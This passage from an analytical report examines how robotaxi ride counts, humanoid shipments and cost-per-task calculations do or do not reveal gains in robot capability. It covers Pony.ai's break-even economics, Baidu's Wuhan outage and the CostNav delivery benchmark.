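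WeRide's cars in China averaged just over 21 orders a day in the second quarter and 21 in the third, so orders kept pace as the fleet grew. However, the cars in China make up most of its fleet but bring in less than 10% of its robotaxi revenue. The rest comes from abroad, where it has about 600 cars in the Middle East and smaller projects elsewhere. Pony.ai does not regularly publish orders per car, though ChoZan cites 23 a day for its newest model in Shenzhen in February. Wang's figure of 15 to 20 a day for WeRide in Abu Dhabi is for ride requests, some of which may not have become rides.

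Baidu has moved in the opposite direction. Apollo Go completed 3.2 million driverless rides in the first quarter of 2026, an average of about 246,000 a week, with a peak above 350,000. Baidu (2026) reported for the third quarter that driverless rides in Shenzhen had risen by about 170% in three months and that the service had reached 30 cities, but it gave no total number of rides. The Shenzhen increase can't be converted into a number of rides without the starting figure. Baidu also reported a distance of 34 million kilometres (21 million miles), which is less than Waymo drove in California alone and may include cars with a safety driver. Asianet Newsable's *BIDU's GPU Cloud Revenue Soars 283% In Q2* gives cumulative totals of more than 350 million autonomous kilometres, of which more than 240 million were fully driverless.

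Tesla and Zoox are harder to place in the series. Stumpf writes that Tesla started its autonomous rides only in 2025 and is not close to Waymo's scale. When Tesla launched in Austin, an employee sat in the passenger seat, so counting its early robotaxis with other fleets would have mixed supervised cars with driverless ones. Zoox opened its Las Vegas service in September 2025 with free rides because it did not yet have permission to charge. A count of its paid rides would have been zero, even though its driverless cars were carrying passengers.

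### What holds a fleet back

Companies choose where their cars operate. Of the places in Herger's table, only Denver regularly gets heavy snow, and it had a few dozen of Waymo's 3,800 cars. The other places are mostly warm cities, so a large fleet is good evidence of reliable driving there but weak evidence about icy roads.

Permits can make progress look sudden. The area Waymo reports on in California grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18 after the CPUC approved an expansion in August, without a matching jump in the cars' capability. The regulator withholds the number of trips in each tract, so there may have been few rides in the new area. In China, authorities reportedly suspended new permits after the Wuhan failure, though Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running. If their fleets then grew more slowly, the cause would have been another company's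 failure.

Fleet growth also depends on money and vehicle supply. Stumpf reports that Waymo raised $5 billion in debt for its expansion and depends on Hyundai and the Chinese carmaker Geely for new vehicles. Uber, which buys access to other companies' technology, plans to spend $10 billion to have 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Michael Brous, finance chief of the ride-hailing company Lyft, told Reuters robotaxis would take "a long time" to scale meaningfully. He blamed hardware, regulation, operations and a public backlash against AI.

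A company that runs thousands of driverless cars in public for months has probably reached a minimum standard of reliability in those places, because frequent serious failures would bring lawsuits and bans. But when a fleet stops growing, that does not show that its software has stopped improving, because the company may have run out of permits, cars or money.

### From an order to useful work

Companies announce robot totals from every stage before productive use. An ordered robot has a buyer who has agreed to take it, sometimes only in principle. A shipped robot has left its maker. An installed robot is set up where it is meant to work. A robot is in productive use when it does a job that somebody would otherwise have paid for a person or another machine to do.

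These stages can be far apart for robotaxis. Lee says Pony.ai has more than 4,000 vehicles "committed" for overseas partnerships, but according to the company's filing they are still under negotiation, and none is part of the fleet of 2,768. Lyft, which looks after Waymo's cars in Nashville, earns a fee for each car available outside the depot, so it is paid at the installed stage even if nobody books a ride. Only completed rides show the last stage, and Lyft declined to tell Reuters how many cars it has in Nashville or how busy they are.

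Most published figures for humanoids are from the earlier stages. UBTech, a Chinese maker of factory humanoids, announced orders worth about 1.3 billion yuan for 2025. It built its thousandth Walker S2 robot that December but had delivered only a little over 500, and neither figure shows how many were working.

### Who buys humanoids?

The research firm Omdia estimated makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, more than the combined robotaxi fleets of Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide in the autumn of 2026. Omdia put the Chinese company AgiBot first with 5,168 and Unitree second with 4,200. Unitree's count is uncertain by about 30%, because the company said it had shipped more than 5,500, which would have put it first. A difference in definition would not obviously explain the gap, since Unitree's figure excluded two-armed robots on wheels, which some counts of humanoids include.

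Who buys humanoid robots matters more than how many are shipped. In its prospectus for a Shanghai stock listing, Unitree attributed nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to research and education, and the smallest share to industrial customers. The shares of robots sold may differ because models vary widely in price.

| Buyer | What the robot usually does | What a sale shows |
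|---|---|---|
| Universities and laboratories | Runs the buyer's experiments | The body is sturdy and cheap enough to study |
| Event, retail and rental firms | Dances, greets people, attracts a crowd | Balance and planned movement, with little handling of objects |
| Data-collection centres | Copies a person's movements to produce training data | The hardware can do the motions under human control |
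| Public bodies | Varies, from reception work to trials | Often a wish to support local industry |
| Factories and warehouses | Moves or sorts goods | Possible paid work, depending on hours and output |

A laboratory may buy a humanoid because the robot cannot yet do much and the researchers want to write the software themselves. Such purchases are therefore good evidence about motors and prices, but very weak evidence about what the robot can do when it arrives. Rental is closer to paid work, because the customer pays for each appearance. But a dance is mostly a planned sequence on a clear floor, which the robot can repeat at the next event.

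Robots used for data collection are easy to mistake for robots in industrial use. They may fold clothes or stack boxes all day at realistic benches, but a person controls each one directly, as with the teleoperated humanoids described earlier, and their output is a recording. These purchases will have contributed to progress if the recordings eventually lead to better control programs, but the number of robots bought does not measure that contribution.

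Public purchases also reflect policy. A local government may buy 50 humanoids for a training centre to attract a manufacturer to the city, and that reason would still hold if the robots worked half as well. Many data-collection centres have public funding, so some robots could fit two categories. Shares by buyer are therefore approximate unless the maker explains how it classified each sale.

### Humanoids with a work record

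In November 2025, the American company Figure published one of the most detailed accounts of humanoid robots doing factory work. Its Figure 02 robots moved sheet-metal parts from racks to a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The company reported that the robots worked ten-hour weekday shifts, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, which went into over 30,000 cars.

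The totals work out to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds, and about three parts per car. Figure gave a cycle time of 84 seconds. If each cycle covered three parts, a robot running without a break would have loaded about 129 an hour, and the actual average was 56% of that. Either waiting for the production line or faults could explain much of the difference, but the published totals do not distinguish between them. The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts for one robot, or about 25 weeks at five shifts a week.

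This record shows productive use in a real factory, on a task where a misplaced part would matter. But the job was narrow, like Dyna Robotics' towel folding. The robot handled a small set of known parts in one place, which a conventional arm can often do. Figure also compiled the numbers itself and had an incentive to impress investors.

Agility Robotics, another American maker, reported in the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. It did not report running hours, so readers cannot calculate an hourly rate. Digit began commercial work there in mid-2024. Over about 17 months of five-day weeks, the total averages roughly 270 boxes a day, shared among an unstated number of robots. That could be a light load even for one robot.

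For both robotaxis and humanoids, the work done is best shown by counts of finished jobs, such as rides with a passenger aboard, parts placed in the fixture, or boxes moved. These counts are much more useful when reported with the hours worked and the amount of human help, because a total of 100,000 can come from one busy robot or a dozen that are mostly idle. If humanoid makers published paid working hours per robot shipped, readers could distinguish heavier use of each robot from growth in the number of robots, as they can with rides per vehicle for robotaxis.

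If Waymo's cars average 15 mph, as assumed earlier, its California fleet drove about 24,000 hours a day in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the fleet would match Figure's 1,250 hours in about 75 minutes.

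## What does cost per task add?

Counts of finished rides or loaded parts show how much work robots do, but a firm deciding whether to use them also needs to know what each finished job costs. Cost per task combines most of the figures in the earlier sections, because speed, failures, human help and working hours all affect it. It also depends on prices and interest rates, which are unrelated to a robot's skill.

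### The formula

For a robot cell, meaning an arm with its gripper, cameras and safety equipment, the calculation is:

cost per task = ((capital + upkeep + software) / hours + attendance) / tasks per hour

Capital, upkeep and software are yearly costs, and capital is the purchase price spread over the machine's life with interest. Hours are the number of hours the cell works in a year. Attendance is the hourly cost of the people who tend the cell, on site or remotely, divided by the number of cells they look after. Tasks per hour should be the effective rate, after retries and stoppages.

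| Term | What changes it | Does it reflect capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Hardware price, interest rate, machine's life | Hardly |
| Upkeep | Wear, repair prices, collisions | Partly |
| Software | Licence fees, work to add new products | Partly |
| Hours | Demand, shifts, breakdowns | Hardly |
| Attendance | Failures, recovery time, wages, staffing rules | Largely |
| Tasks per hour | Speed, failures, mix of items | Largely |

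Suppose a picking cell costs $45,000 a year and runs for 2,500 hours, which comes to $18 an hour. An attendant paid $30 an hour looks after ten cells, adding $3 an hour to the cost of each. At 600 picks an hour, each pick costs 3.5 cents. The table shows the effect of changing one of these figures at a time.

| Change | Cost per pick |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 cents |
| Twice the hours | 2.0 cents |
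| Half the yearly cost of the cell | 2.0 cents |
| Twice as many cells per attendant | 3.25 cents |
| Twice the picks per hour | 1.75 cents |

Doubling the hours cuts the cost by 43% with the same robot and requires only enough orders for a second shift. Doubling the cells per attendant would usually require robots that fail about half as often, yet it saves only 7%, because attendance was already a small part of the cost. Doubling the speed saves the most, since it spreads every other cost over more picks, but it would require a far better robot.

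Cost per pick also depends on the interest rate. If the cell cost $150,000 and were paid off over five years, the yearly payment would be about $34,600 at 5% interest and $39,600 at 10%. The higher rate adds 0.33 cents to each pick, which is more than doubling the cells per attendant would save.

Hardware prices can change which robot is better value. In the earlier example with a ten-second recovery time, robot A handled 783 items an hour with few hard failures, while robot B handled 1,059 but had many more hard failures. If the helper costs $30 an hour and the firm pays only for the seconds spent on recoveries, a machine cost of $18 an hour gives 2.4 cents per item for A and 2.0 for B. At $5 an hour, A costs 0.72 cents per item and B costs 0.81. The two cost the same per item when the machine cost is about $7.50 an hour. As machines get more expensive, higher output per machine matters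 more relative to savings on labour.

The formula also needs a term for mistakes that cost money after the robot has finished the task. Amazon's stowing robot damaged about one item for every 350 it stowed. Assuming a damaged item costs $10 to replace, damage would add 2.8 cents to each successful stow, nearly as much as the total cost of a pick in the example above.

### Profit per robotaxi

Pony.ai has published more about the economics of each vehicle than most robotaxi companies. In November 2025 it said that its seventh-generation cars had broken even across Guangzhou, with each car averaging about 299 yuan in net revenue and 23 orders a day, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Costs equal revenue at break-even, so each ride cost about 13 yuan, or just under $2. Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* (2026) reports that the cars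 also broke even in Shenzhen in February 2026.

These figures are the company's own calculations and cover only the cost of running the cars. Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) lists the included costs as depreciation of the car and its driving equipment, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff. The figures leave out head-office research, the cost of starting in new cities, and overseas expansion.

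The costs it leaves out are large. In the third quarter of 2026, Pony.ai made a gross profit of $7.9 million and spent $76.6 million on operating expenses. Its robotaxi fleet averaged roughly 2,370 cars over the quarter, so it spent about $350 per car per day, eight times what a car earned in Guangzhou at break-even. Pony.ai spent some of that money on its trucks, but most of the gap would remain without them. Lee reports that Wang Haojun, the finance chief, has said the company will reach positive cash flow only with 40,000 to 50,000 robotaxis in large Chinese cities. With 45,000 cars and the same spending, operating expenses would fall below $20 per car per day, even if the cars drove no better.

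Whether to count research costs depends on the question. A manager deciding whether to put one more car in Guangzhou should ignore them, because the company has to pay them either way, but an investor asking whether robotaxis are profitable should include them.

Cheaper hardware has improved the economics of Pony.ai's robotaxis. S&P Global's *Pony AI's vision for robo-taxis* reports that the parts for its seventh-generation driving kit cost 70% less than those for the sixth. In its press release *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026), the company expects the complete 2027 car to cost less than 230,000 yuan. Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) reports that Peng Jun, the chief executive, called this cheaper than the basic Tesla Model 3. A price of 230,000 yuan spread over an assumed five years is 126 yuan a day, or 5.5 yuan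 per ride at 23 rides a day. A cheaper kit mainly reflects better manufacturing, though software that drives equally well with cheaper sensors has improved too.

Demand had a similar effect. S&P Global gives an earlier average of 15 orders per car per day. If a car cost 299 yuan a day to run regardless of the number of orders, going from 15 orders to 23 would have cut the cost per ride from 20 yuan to 13. The actual saving would have been a little smaller, because some costs, such as charging, rise with the number of rides.

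Attendance is the term in the formula that outsiders would most like to know. Lou Tiancheng, the company's technology chief, says that 100 robotaxis need only three people for daily operations. Huxiu notes that public information does not show whether those three include remote assistants, engineering support or head-office staff. It also reports that the company had 481 operations staff at the end of 2025, when the fleet was a little over 1,000 cars. That is more than 40 people per 100 cars. Both numbers could be accurate, because those staff also worked on trucks and covered several shifts, and the fleet has since more than doubled. The right figure for the formula is probably between them.

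WeRide broke even per vehicle in Abu Dhabi by removing the safety drivers, according to Gasgoo. If a safety driver costs $15 an hour and a car completes two rides an hour, the driver adds $7.50 to the cost of each ride. A remote operator on the same wage who serves 20 cars would add about 38 cents. This saving reflects capability, since a company cannot safely remove the driver from a poor robotaxi, but when it can do so also depends on the regulator.

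Companies can also lower their own costs by shifting them to partners. Pony.ai increasingly uses "co-built" fleets, in which partners buy the cars and Pony.ai supplies the driving system. Lee reports that depreciation makes up about half of the company's total costs, so moving every car to a partner could halve its apparent cost per ride without making the ride cheaper to provide. A sound cost per ride has to include everyone's spending.

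Reports differ even on whether Pony.ai's loss grew or shrank in 2025. Gasgoo says that the company's net loss narrowed by 72% to $76.8 million. Caixin Global's *Pony AI Achieves Per-Vehicle Profit Milestone in Two Cities* (2026) says that the company's non-GAAP loss widened by more than 30% to 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $175 million). Non-GAAP figures leave out items that a company considers unrepresentative of its business, so the same year's accounts could support either trend.

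### Fares and Waymo's costs

A fare can be above or below the cost of the ride. A company may subsidise fares to attract its first customers, or charge extra when it has too few cars for the demand. Zoox's free rides in Las Vegas still cost the company money. Profit per vehicle is therefore a less useful measure of a robot than cost per ride, because it depends on fares, which vary with the local price of a taxi.

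On Pony.ai's record day in Shenzhen, 22 March 2026, each of its newest cars earned 394 yuan from 25 orders, according to Gasgoo. That was 32% more revenue per car than at break-even in Guangzhou, but only 9% more orders. The rest of the increase came from revenue per order, which rose from about 13 yuan to 15.8, possibly because trips were longer or discounts smaller. Using a record day also makes the comparison more favorable than a typical day would.

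Pony AI also says in its third-quarter filing that its European expansion concentrates on markets with higher fares, naming London and Manchester. A car that loses money in a Chinese city might make a profit in one of these markets with the same software, unless higher wages, rents and insurance absorbed the extra fare revenue.

For Waymo, the operating figures in earlier sections allow a rough estimate of only one part of the cost per ride, remote help. Its remote agents together work 11,760 hours a week, and in February 2026 its cars gave over 400,000 paid rides a week, so a ride took at most 106 seconds of paid agent time on average. At an assumed $30 an hour, that is 88 cents a ride. The true cost is probably lower because many of the agents work in the Philippines, so remote help is unlikely to decide whether Waymo makes money.

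The car's cost per ride depends partly on assumptions about its price and lifespan. If a Waymo vehicle cost $100,000 and lasted five years, it would cost $55 a day before interest. That is $2.28 a ride in California, where Waymo's cars average about 24 rides a day, and $5 elsewhere, where they average about 11. The same car running the same software would cost more than twice as much per ride in a newer market.

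If the cost of each mile stayed the same, the growing share of empty miles in California also raised Waymo's cost per passenger mile by 13% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though its collision rate fell. These sums leave out depots, cleaning, charging, insurance and repairs, so they are far from a full cost per ride and cannot show whether Waymo's fares cover its costs.

### Delivery robots that lose money on every trip

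Researchers have started to calculate costs themselves, which lets readers see every assumption. *CostNav* (Seong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot carrying food along city pavements and converts the results into dollars. A delivery that arrives on time with the food intact earns $3.49, the fee a campus delivery service charges. The robot's costs include electricity, refunds, repairs, damaged property and injuries to pedestrians.

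A later version of the benchmark tests seven control programs, and all seven lose money on every run, even without counting the price of the robot. Three of them show how the results vary. CANVAS is a learned program that follows a sketched route, Nav2 is a conventional planner, and NavDP is a learned program that uses an image of its destination and the coordinates to steer towards it.

| Program | Successful deliveries | Operating cost per run | Loss per run | Operating cost per successful delivery |
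|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | 70% | $30.85 | $28.40 | $44 |
| Nav2 with GPS | 46% | $38.95 | $37.34 | $85 |
| NavDP | 0% | $15.75 | $15.75 | None succeeded |

NavDP has the smallest loss of the seven because it hardly moved and so hit fewer things. It averaged 0.07 metres per second and ran out of time on 91% of its runs. Dividing the loss by completed deliveries, as cost per task requires, puts CANVAS first. The last column is calculated from the benchmark's results, which don't include it.

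Accidents account for about 87% of CANVAS's operating cost. The purchase price and data collection add only 67 cents a run if the robot completes the 18,250 runs that Seong and colleagues expect in its two-year life. Unlike in the warehouse example, capability matters most here, because a robot that drove this badly would lose money even if it were free. Seong and colleagues calculate that, even with no other costs, spoiling 9.8% of meals or striking property on 3% of runs would wipe out the $3.49 fee.

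The pedestrian costs are the least certain part. Seong and colleagues take injury costs from car crashes and scale them down by the robot's weight, but they point out that every program still loses money with this cost set to zero. The simulated trips are also short. CANVAS averaged about 90 metres per run, while the benchmark's figure for a real delivery is 4 kilometres. If accidents increase with distance, the estimated losses are too low.

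The benchmark also leaves operator labour out of the cost, an omission that works in the same direction. It lists a wage of $24 an hour and one operator for every four robots, which would add $2.20 to an average delivery of 22 minutes. If the robot needed physical help on only 1 delivery in 500, a rate that Serve Robotics has reported, repairs would fall to about 7 cents per delivery. With capital at 67 cents, the operator would then account for three-quarters of a total of about $2.90, before any refunds or accidents. Raising the number of robots per operator would then matter far more than it does for a picking cell.

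Seong and colleagues also tried CANVAS on a real robot. It completed five of eight deliveries and lost $19.65 a run, results they consider close to those from the simulation. With eight runs, the true success rate could be from about 25% to 91%. One collision with a fence accounts for nearly a third of the loss.

### Stocking supermarket shelves

In *From Pixels to Shelf*, Peron, Fernandez-Ayala and Segelmark (2025) estimated the cost of using a wheeled robot with a telescopic arm to move cans and small boxes from a cart to the shelves of a mock supermarket. The robot placed 98.3% of 724 items correctly, but only 87% of its 70 stocking jobs went entirely as planned. It took an average of 68.2 seconds per item. People are about ten times as fast, based on published stocking times.

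The robot was nevertheless cheaper per year. Peron and colleagues assumed a $25,000 robot with a working life of 5,000 hours, eight-hour daily shifts and two hours of maintenance a week. They concluded that autonomous operation "reduced costs considerably compared to humans", while remote driving was uneconomic because it added a driver's salary to the cost of the robot.

However, the robot stocks about a tenth as many items in a year as a person does, so comparing annual costs makes it look cheaper per item than it is. The study's joint index accounts for this by dividing 1,000 by the product of annual cost and time per item. The index is 2.18 for people, 0.75 for the autonomous robot and 0.24 for remote driving. If all three work the same number of hours, the index is proportional to items stocked per dollar, so an item stocked by the robot costs 2.9 times as much as one stocked by a person,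 and an item stocked by remote driving costs nine times as much. If the person's annual cost instead covers 2,080 hours and the robot's covers 2,920, an item stocked by the robot still costs about twice as much as one stocked by a person.

The purchase price alone makes the robot more expensive per item than a person. It comes to $5 an hour over the 5,000-hour life, or 9.5 cents per item. A person working ten times as fast at an illustrative $25 an hour would cost 4.7 cents. The robot would have to last twice as long for its purchase price to match that. Longer shifts would not help as they did for the picking cell, because the robot wears out after a fixed number of hours, so its purchase price per hour stays the same.

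Peron and colleagues list no cost for software, electricity or supervision. Supervision could decide whether the robots save money. In nearly 14 hours of work, only one job failed badly enough that a person had to step in, so one attendant might look after many robots. But ten robots together stock shelves only about as fast as one person. A store with one attendant for every ten robots would pay for as much labour as if the attendant had stocked the shelves, and would also pay for the robots.

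The robot's conditions were also easier than a store's. It left 3 centimetres between most items instead of the usual 3 millimetres or so, which would fit fewer items on a shelf, and someone had to place the cart nearby. The software was faster and more accurate when the team had trained a recognition model for the specific product. The cost figures don't include the work of preparing a model for every product in a supermarket.

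Peron and colleagues attribute about 80% of the difference in speed to hardware. Even if better software eliminated the rest, each item would still take about 56 seconds, eight times as long as a person takes.

### One number or several

Cost per task is arguably the best single measure of a working robot. It settles trade-offs that other figures leave open, such as whether a faster robot is worth its extra failures. A firm can also compare it directly with the cost of having a worker do the task. If the calculation includes every cost, the figure is harder to make look better than it is, because a company that speeds up its robots by adding helpers has to count the helpers' wages.

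The argument against cost per task is that it mixes the robot's performance with its circumstances. Wages affect the robot's cost only through the people who attend it, but hardware prices, interest and demand can change that cost more than years of engineering do. A falling cost per task benefits buyers but doesn't clearly show that robots have improved.

Publishing the terms separately would remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose the picking cell's owner reported these figures in two different years:

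| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of the cell | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| Hours worked | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Cells per attendant | 10 | 12 |
| Picks per hour | 600 | 660 |
| Cost per pick | 3.5 cents | 1.74 cents |

The cost per task has halved, but most of the fall came from cheaper equipment and a busier warehouse, which the headline figure alone does not show. Putting the later speed and attendance into the formula with the first year's prices and hours gives 3.1 cents, a fall of only 11%. With the later year's prices and hours, the same technical gains reduce the cost by 13%.

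Even when the terms are given separately, readers still need a description of the work. Suppose that in the later year the owner also began sending the cell soft bags and loose bottles, which people had previously handled, and its speed fell to 450 picks an hour. With the first year's prices, hours and attendance, the cost per pick would rise from 3.5 cents to 4.7, although the robot could now handle more kinds of items.

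## When deployment figures move, is it capability or economics?

In the picking-cell example, the cost per pick rose in the year the owner began sending the robot soft bags and loose bottles. Only someone who knew about the new items could tell that the robot had improved. Most published figures come with less explanation than this one. Robot sales or robotaxi rides can rise because robots have improved, but also because wages went up, hardware or borrowing became cheaper, a regulator issued a permit, demand grew, or a company changed what it reports.

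### One rise, several explanations

Suppose a robot maker's sales grow by 3% for every 1% its robot gains in output per hour, and by 2% for every 1% it cuts the price. Then:

sales growth = 3 × gain in output + 2 × price cut

Sales growth of 30% could mean that the robot became 10% faster at the same price, or that the same robot became 15% cheaper. A 4% gain in speed with a 9% price cut would also give 30%. In this simplified market, an outsider who knew the price had fallen by 9% could work out the gain in speed. Real sales depend on at least five other things, and nobody knows the multipliers.

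Other figures can narrow down the explanation, because each cause should leave different traces.

| Possible cause of a rise | What else should change |
|---|---|
| Better robots | Existing sites need less human help, and sales rise in many countries and industries |
| Higher wages | Sales rise mostly where wages rose, with no change in output per robot-hour |
| Cheaper hardware | The average price per robot falls |
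| Cheaper borrowing | Firms also buy more of other kinds of machinery |
| Looser regulation | The figure jumps soon after the ruling, and only where the ruling applies |
| Stronger demand | Existing robots work longer hours |
| New reporting rules | One series jumps while related ones do not |

Regulation alone can have a large effect on deployment figures. The newsletter The Road to Autonomy opposes a bill that would open Washington, DC, to commercial robotaxis. According to its article *The Great Butter War Comes for Autonomy*, a company would pay $1 million to apply, $5 million for its first permit and 15 cents per mile. The first two fees total $6 million, or $60,000 per car for a fleet of 100 and $6,000 per car for a fleet of 1,000. At the 190 miles a day that Waymo's cars average, the mileage charge would add about $28 per car per day. If the bill became law, small fleets might stay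 out of Washington however well their cars drove.

Several causes usually change together, so the most informative episodes are those in which one changed abruptly and the others had little time to.

### Cruise's permits

Cruise lost its California permits for driverless cars after the pedestrian crash of October 2023, and the number of its driverless cars carrying passengers in the state fell to zero. The software was presumably no worse than it had been a month earlier, so the drop in fleet size did not reflect a drop in capability.

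A failure of the car prompted the ban, so regulation was not the only reason Cruise's fleet shrank. The weakness probably existed before the crash, while the fleet was still growing, so fleet size had made the cars look more reliable than they were. After the ban, it made them look as if they could not drive at all. Fleet size changes when a company or regulator makes a decision, which may come long after the software has changed.

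In December 2024 The Road to Autonomy reported that General Motors had ended Cruise's robotaxi work. That decision ended the deployment record, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's engineers would have fixed the problem.

### The Wuhan stall

The failure of Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan is better documented. Police began receiving reports of cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). Reuters (2026) quoted a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected, while Caixin Global put the number at nearly 100. Some passengers waited up to two hours (Gioino, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, 2026). Experts suspected a broken communications link (Internet Info Agency, 2026), but that was not an official finding. The cars were running again the next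 morning (ChinaEVHome, *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault*, 2026).

The regulatory response lasted longer. Ministries issued a rectification order on 14 April. Gioino, citing Bloomberg, writes that Beijing then suspended new self-driving permits nationwide, which stopped companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities.

Baidu's own figures for the period point in different directions:

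| Period | Fully driverless rides | Cities | Total autonomous distance to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | over 2.2 million | – | – |
| October–December 2025 | 3.4 million | 22 (October) | over 240 million km (October) |
| January–March 2026 | 3.2 million | 27 | – |
| April–June 2026 | not published | 28 (August) | over 350 million km (August) |
| July–September 2026 | not published | 30 (October) | over 390 million km (October) |

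The 2025 ride totals come from China Daily and Baidu, and the October 2025 figures from City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Baidu (2026) gave the August figures but no ride total for the quarter after the stall.

The number of cities kept rising despite the failure and the permit freeze, because Baidu was expanding abroad and its "global footprint" can include places where it only tests. The failure also had little visible effect on distance driven. The fleet drove roughly 110 million kilometres between October 2025 and mid-August 2026, or 11 to 12 million a month. In the third quarter of 2026 it drove about 34 million, or 11 million a month.

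Rides probably fell sharply even though the cars kept driving. Baidu said total rides had passed 20 million by February 2026, and Quartr's *Baidu (BIDU) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the total at over 23 million in August. If "over 23 million" means less than 24 million, the service gave fewer than 4 million rides in about six months. More than a million of those would have come in March, before the stall. That leaves at most about 145,000 a week for the 20 weeks from April to mid-August, 40% below the first quarter's average of 246,000. This estimate is fragile because Quartr's total does not appear in Baidu's own release.

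The driving software was probably about as good in April as in March. But the stall revealed a weakness that would not show up in crash rates, since police reported no injuries. Wang (2026) argues in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that system-wide failures may be harder for operators to handle than isolated accidents. A fault in a shared system can stop more cars as the fleet grows, even if each car drives better.

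Rival companies offer a cleaner comparison, because nobody learned anything new about their cars from the Wuhan failure. Pony.ai had 1,159 robotaxis in early February, 1,446 in late March and 1,975 at the end of June. It added about 40 cars a week both before and after the failure, then about 60 a week over the summer. The reported freeze therefore had no visible effect on its fleet growth. Pony.ai may have added cars abroad or under existing permits, or counted cars that were still waiting for permission to carry passengers. The freeze may also have been narrower than reported.

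### The boom of 2021

Regulators caused sudden changes in the robotaxi figures, but demand can cause a boom and a slump with no change in the robots or the rules. In factories, the IFR's count of installations rose by about a third in 2021 and fell slightly in 2023. Pandemic restrictions pushed shoppers online, which gave warehouses a similar reason to buy robots in a rush, and growth in online shopping slowed afterwards. The IFR's industrial series does not measure the size of that cycle because it excludes the mobile robots that many warehouses bought.

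A hypothetical warehouse shows how such a cycle works. It needs one robot for every 1,000 orders it ships a day and replaces a tenth of its robots each year. At 100,000 orders a day, it has 100 robots and buys 10 a year. If demand jumps by 30%, it buys 30 more on top of the usual 10. If demand then levels off, it needs only about 13 replacements the next year. Its purchases go from 10 to 40 to 13, although the robot hasn't changed and the warehouse is running more of them than before the jump. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Purchases of long-lasting equipment depend on how fast demand is growing, so they can fall sharply while demand stays high.

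Orders and installations can also move in opposite directions. Europe installed a record number of robots in 2023 partly because suppliers were working through a backlog, so a supplier could have had record deliveries that year while its new orders fell.

Capability probably improved gradually through both halves of the cycle.

### What robots can do and what pays

Robot deployments can grow without robots improving, because robots don't yet do every job they could. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) measured this gap for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 tasks in American businesses outside farming that the software might do, such as checking products for defects. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate the work had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that accurate and compared it with the pay of the workers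 who do the task.

Their simplest example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of a baker's time, so automating it would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Svanberg and colleagues assume that a full system costs $1,765,000 to build and about $243,000 a year to maintain. Over five years, at their 5% discount rate, the system would cost about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing, and save the bakery about $64,000. A firm would need roughly 220 bakers to recover the cost from wage savings alone. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the minimum viable scale.

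They estimated that vision tasks account for 1.6% of pay in these businesses, but that firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for only 0.4% of pay, or 23% of the pay for vision tasks. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised that share to 33% at most. A system that delivered twice the value of a worker raised it to 30%. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%, because many tasks occupy too few people in any one firm.

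With the attractive share at 23%, firms could more than quadruple their use of vision systems if costs fell far enough, even if the systems became no more accurate. Costs would have to fall a long way, because Svanberg and colleagues find that each equal increase in the attractive share requires costs to fall by a similar multiple. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the model, predicts that firms will first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, then slow down while they wait for large cost cuts or new ways of selling the systems. Deployment figures could therefore surge and then stall even if capability improved steadily.

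Some of the same researchers have since put the share lower, at about 11%, in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). Their model lets a firm automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, which is often cheaper because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. If a system takes over half of a task, they count half of the pay, whereas Svanberg and colleagues counted all of it or none. Li and colleagues also used new survey data and a new way of estimating how much labour a system saves. The fall from 23% to 11% is therefore mostly due to the change of method and doesn't show that computer vision became less useful.

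The gap between what is technically possible and what is profitable may be wider for robots than for software. A software company can spread its development costs over thousands of customers, and Svanberg and colleagues find that doing so would make many more tasks worth automating. A robot maker can spread its software costs in the same way, but each customer still needs an arm, a gripper and somebody to install them.

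### Easier work first

Firms usually give robots the easiest profitable work first and move on to harder work as the machines improve or get cheaper. Average performance across all the work can therefore fall even as the robots improve.

Suppose a robotaxi company drives a million miles a year. In the first year, its cars need one intervention every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and one every 1,000 miles in the city centre. The table compares two possible second years. In one, the software improves so that the cars need half as many interventions per mile on both kinds of street, and the company expands in the centre. In the other, the software stays the same and the company leaves the centre.

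| | Suburban miles | City-centre miles | Interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 900,000 | 100,000 | 190 | 5,263 |
| Better software, more city driving | 500,000 | 500,000 | 275 | 3,636 |
| Same software, suburbs only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |

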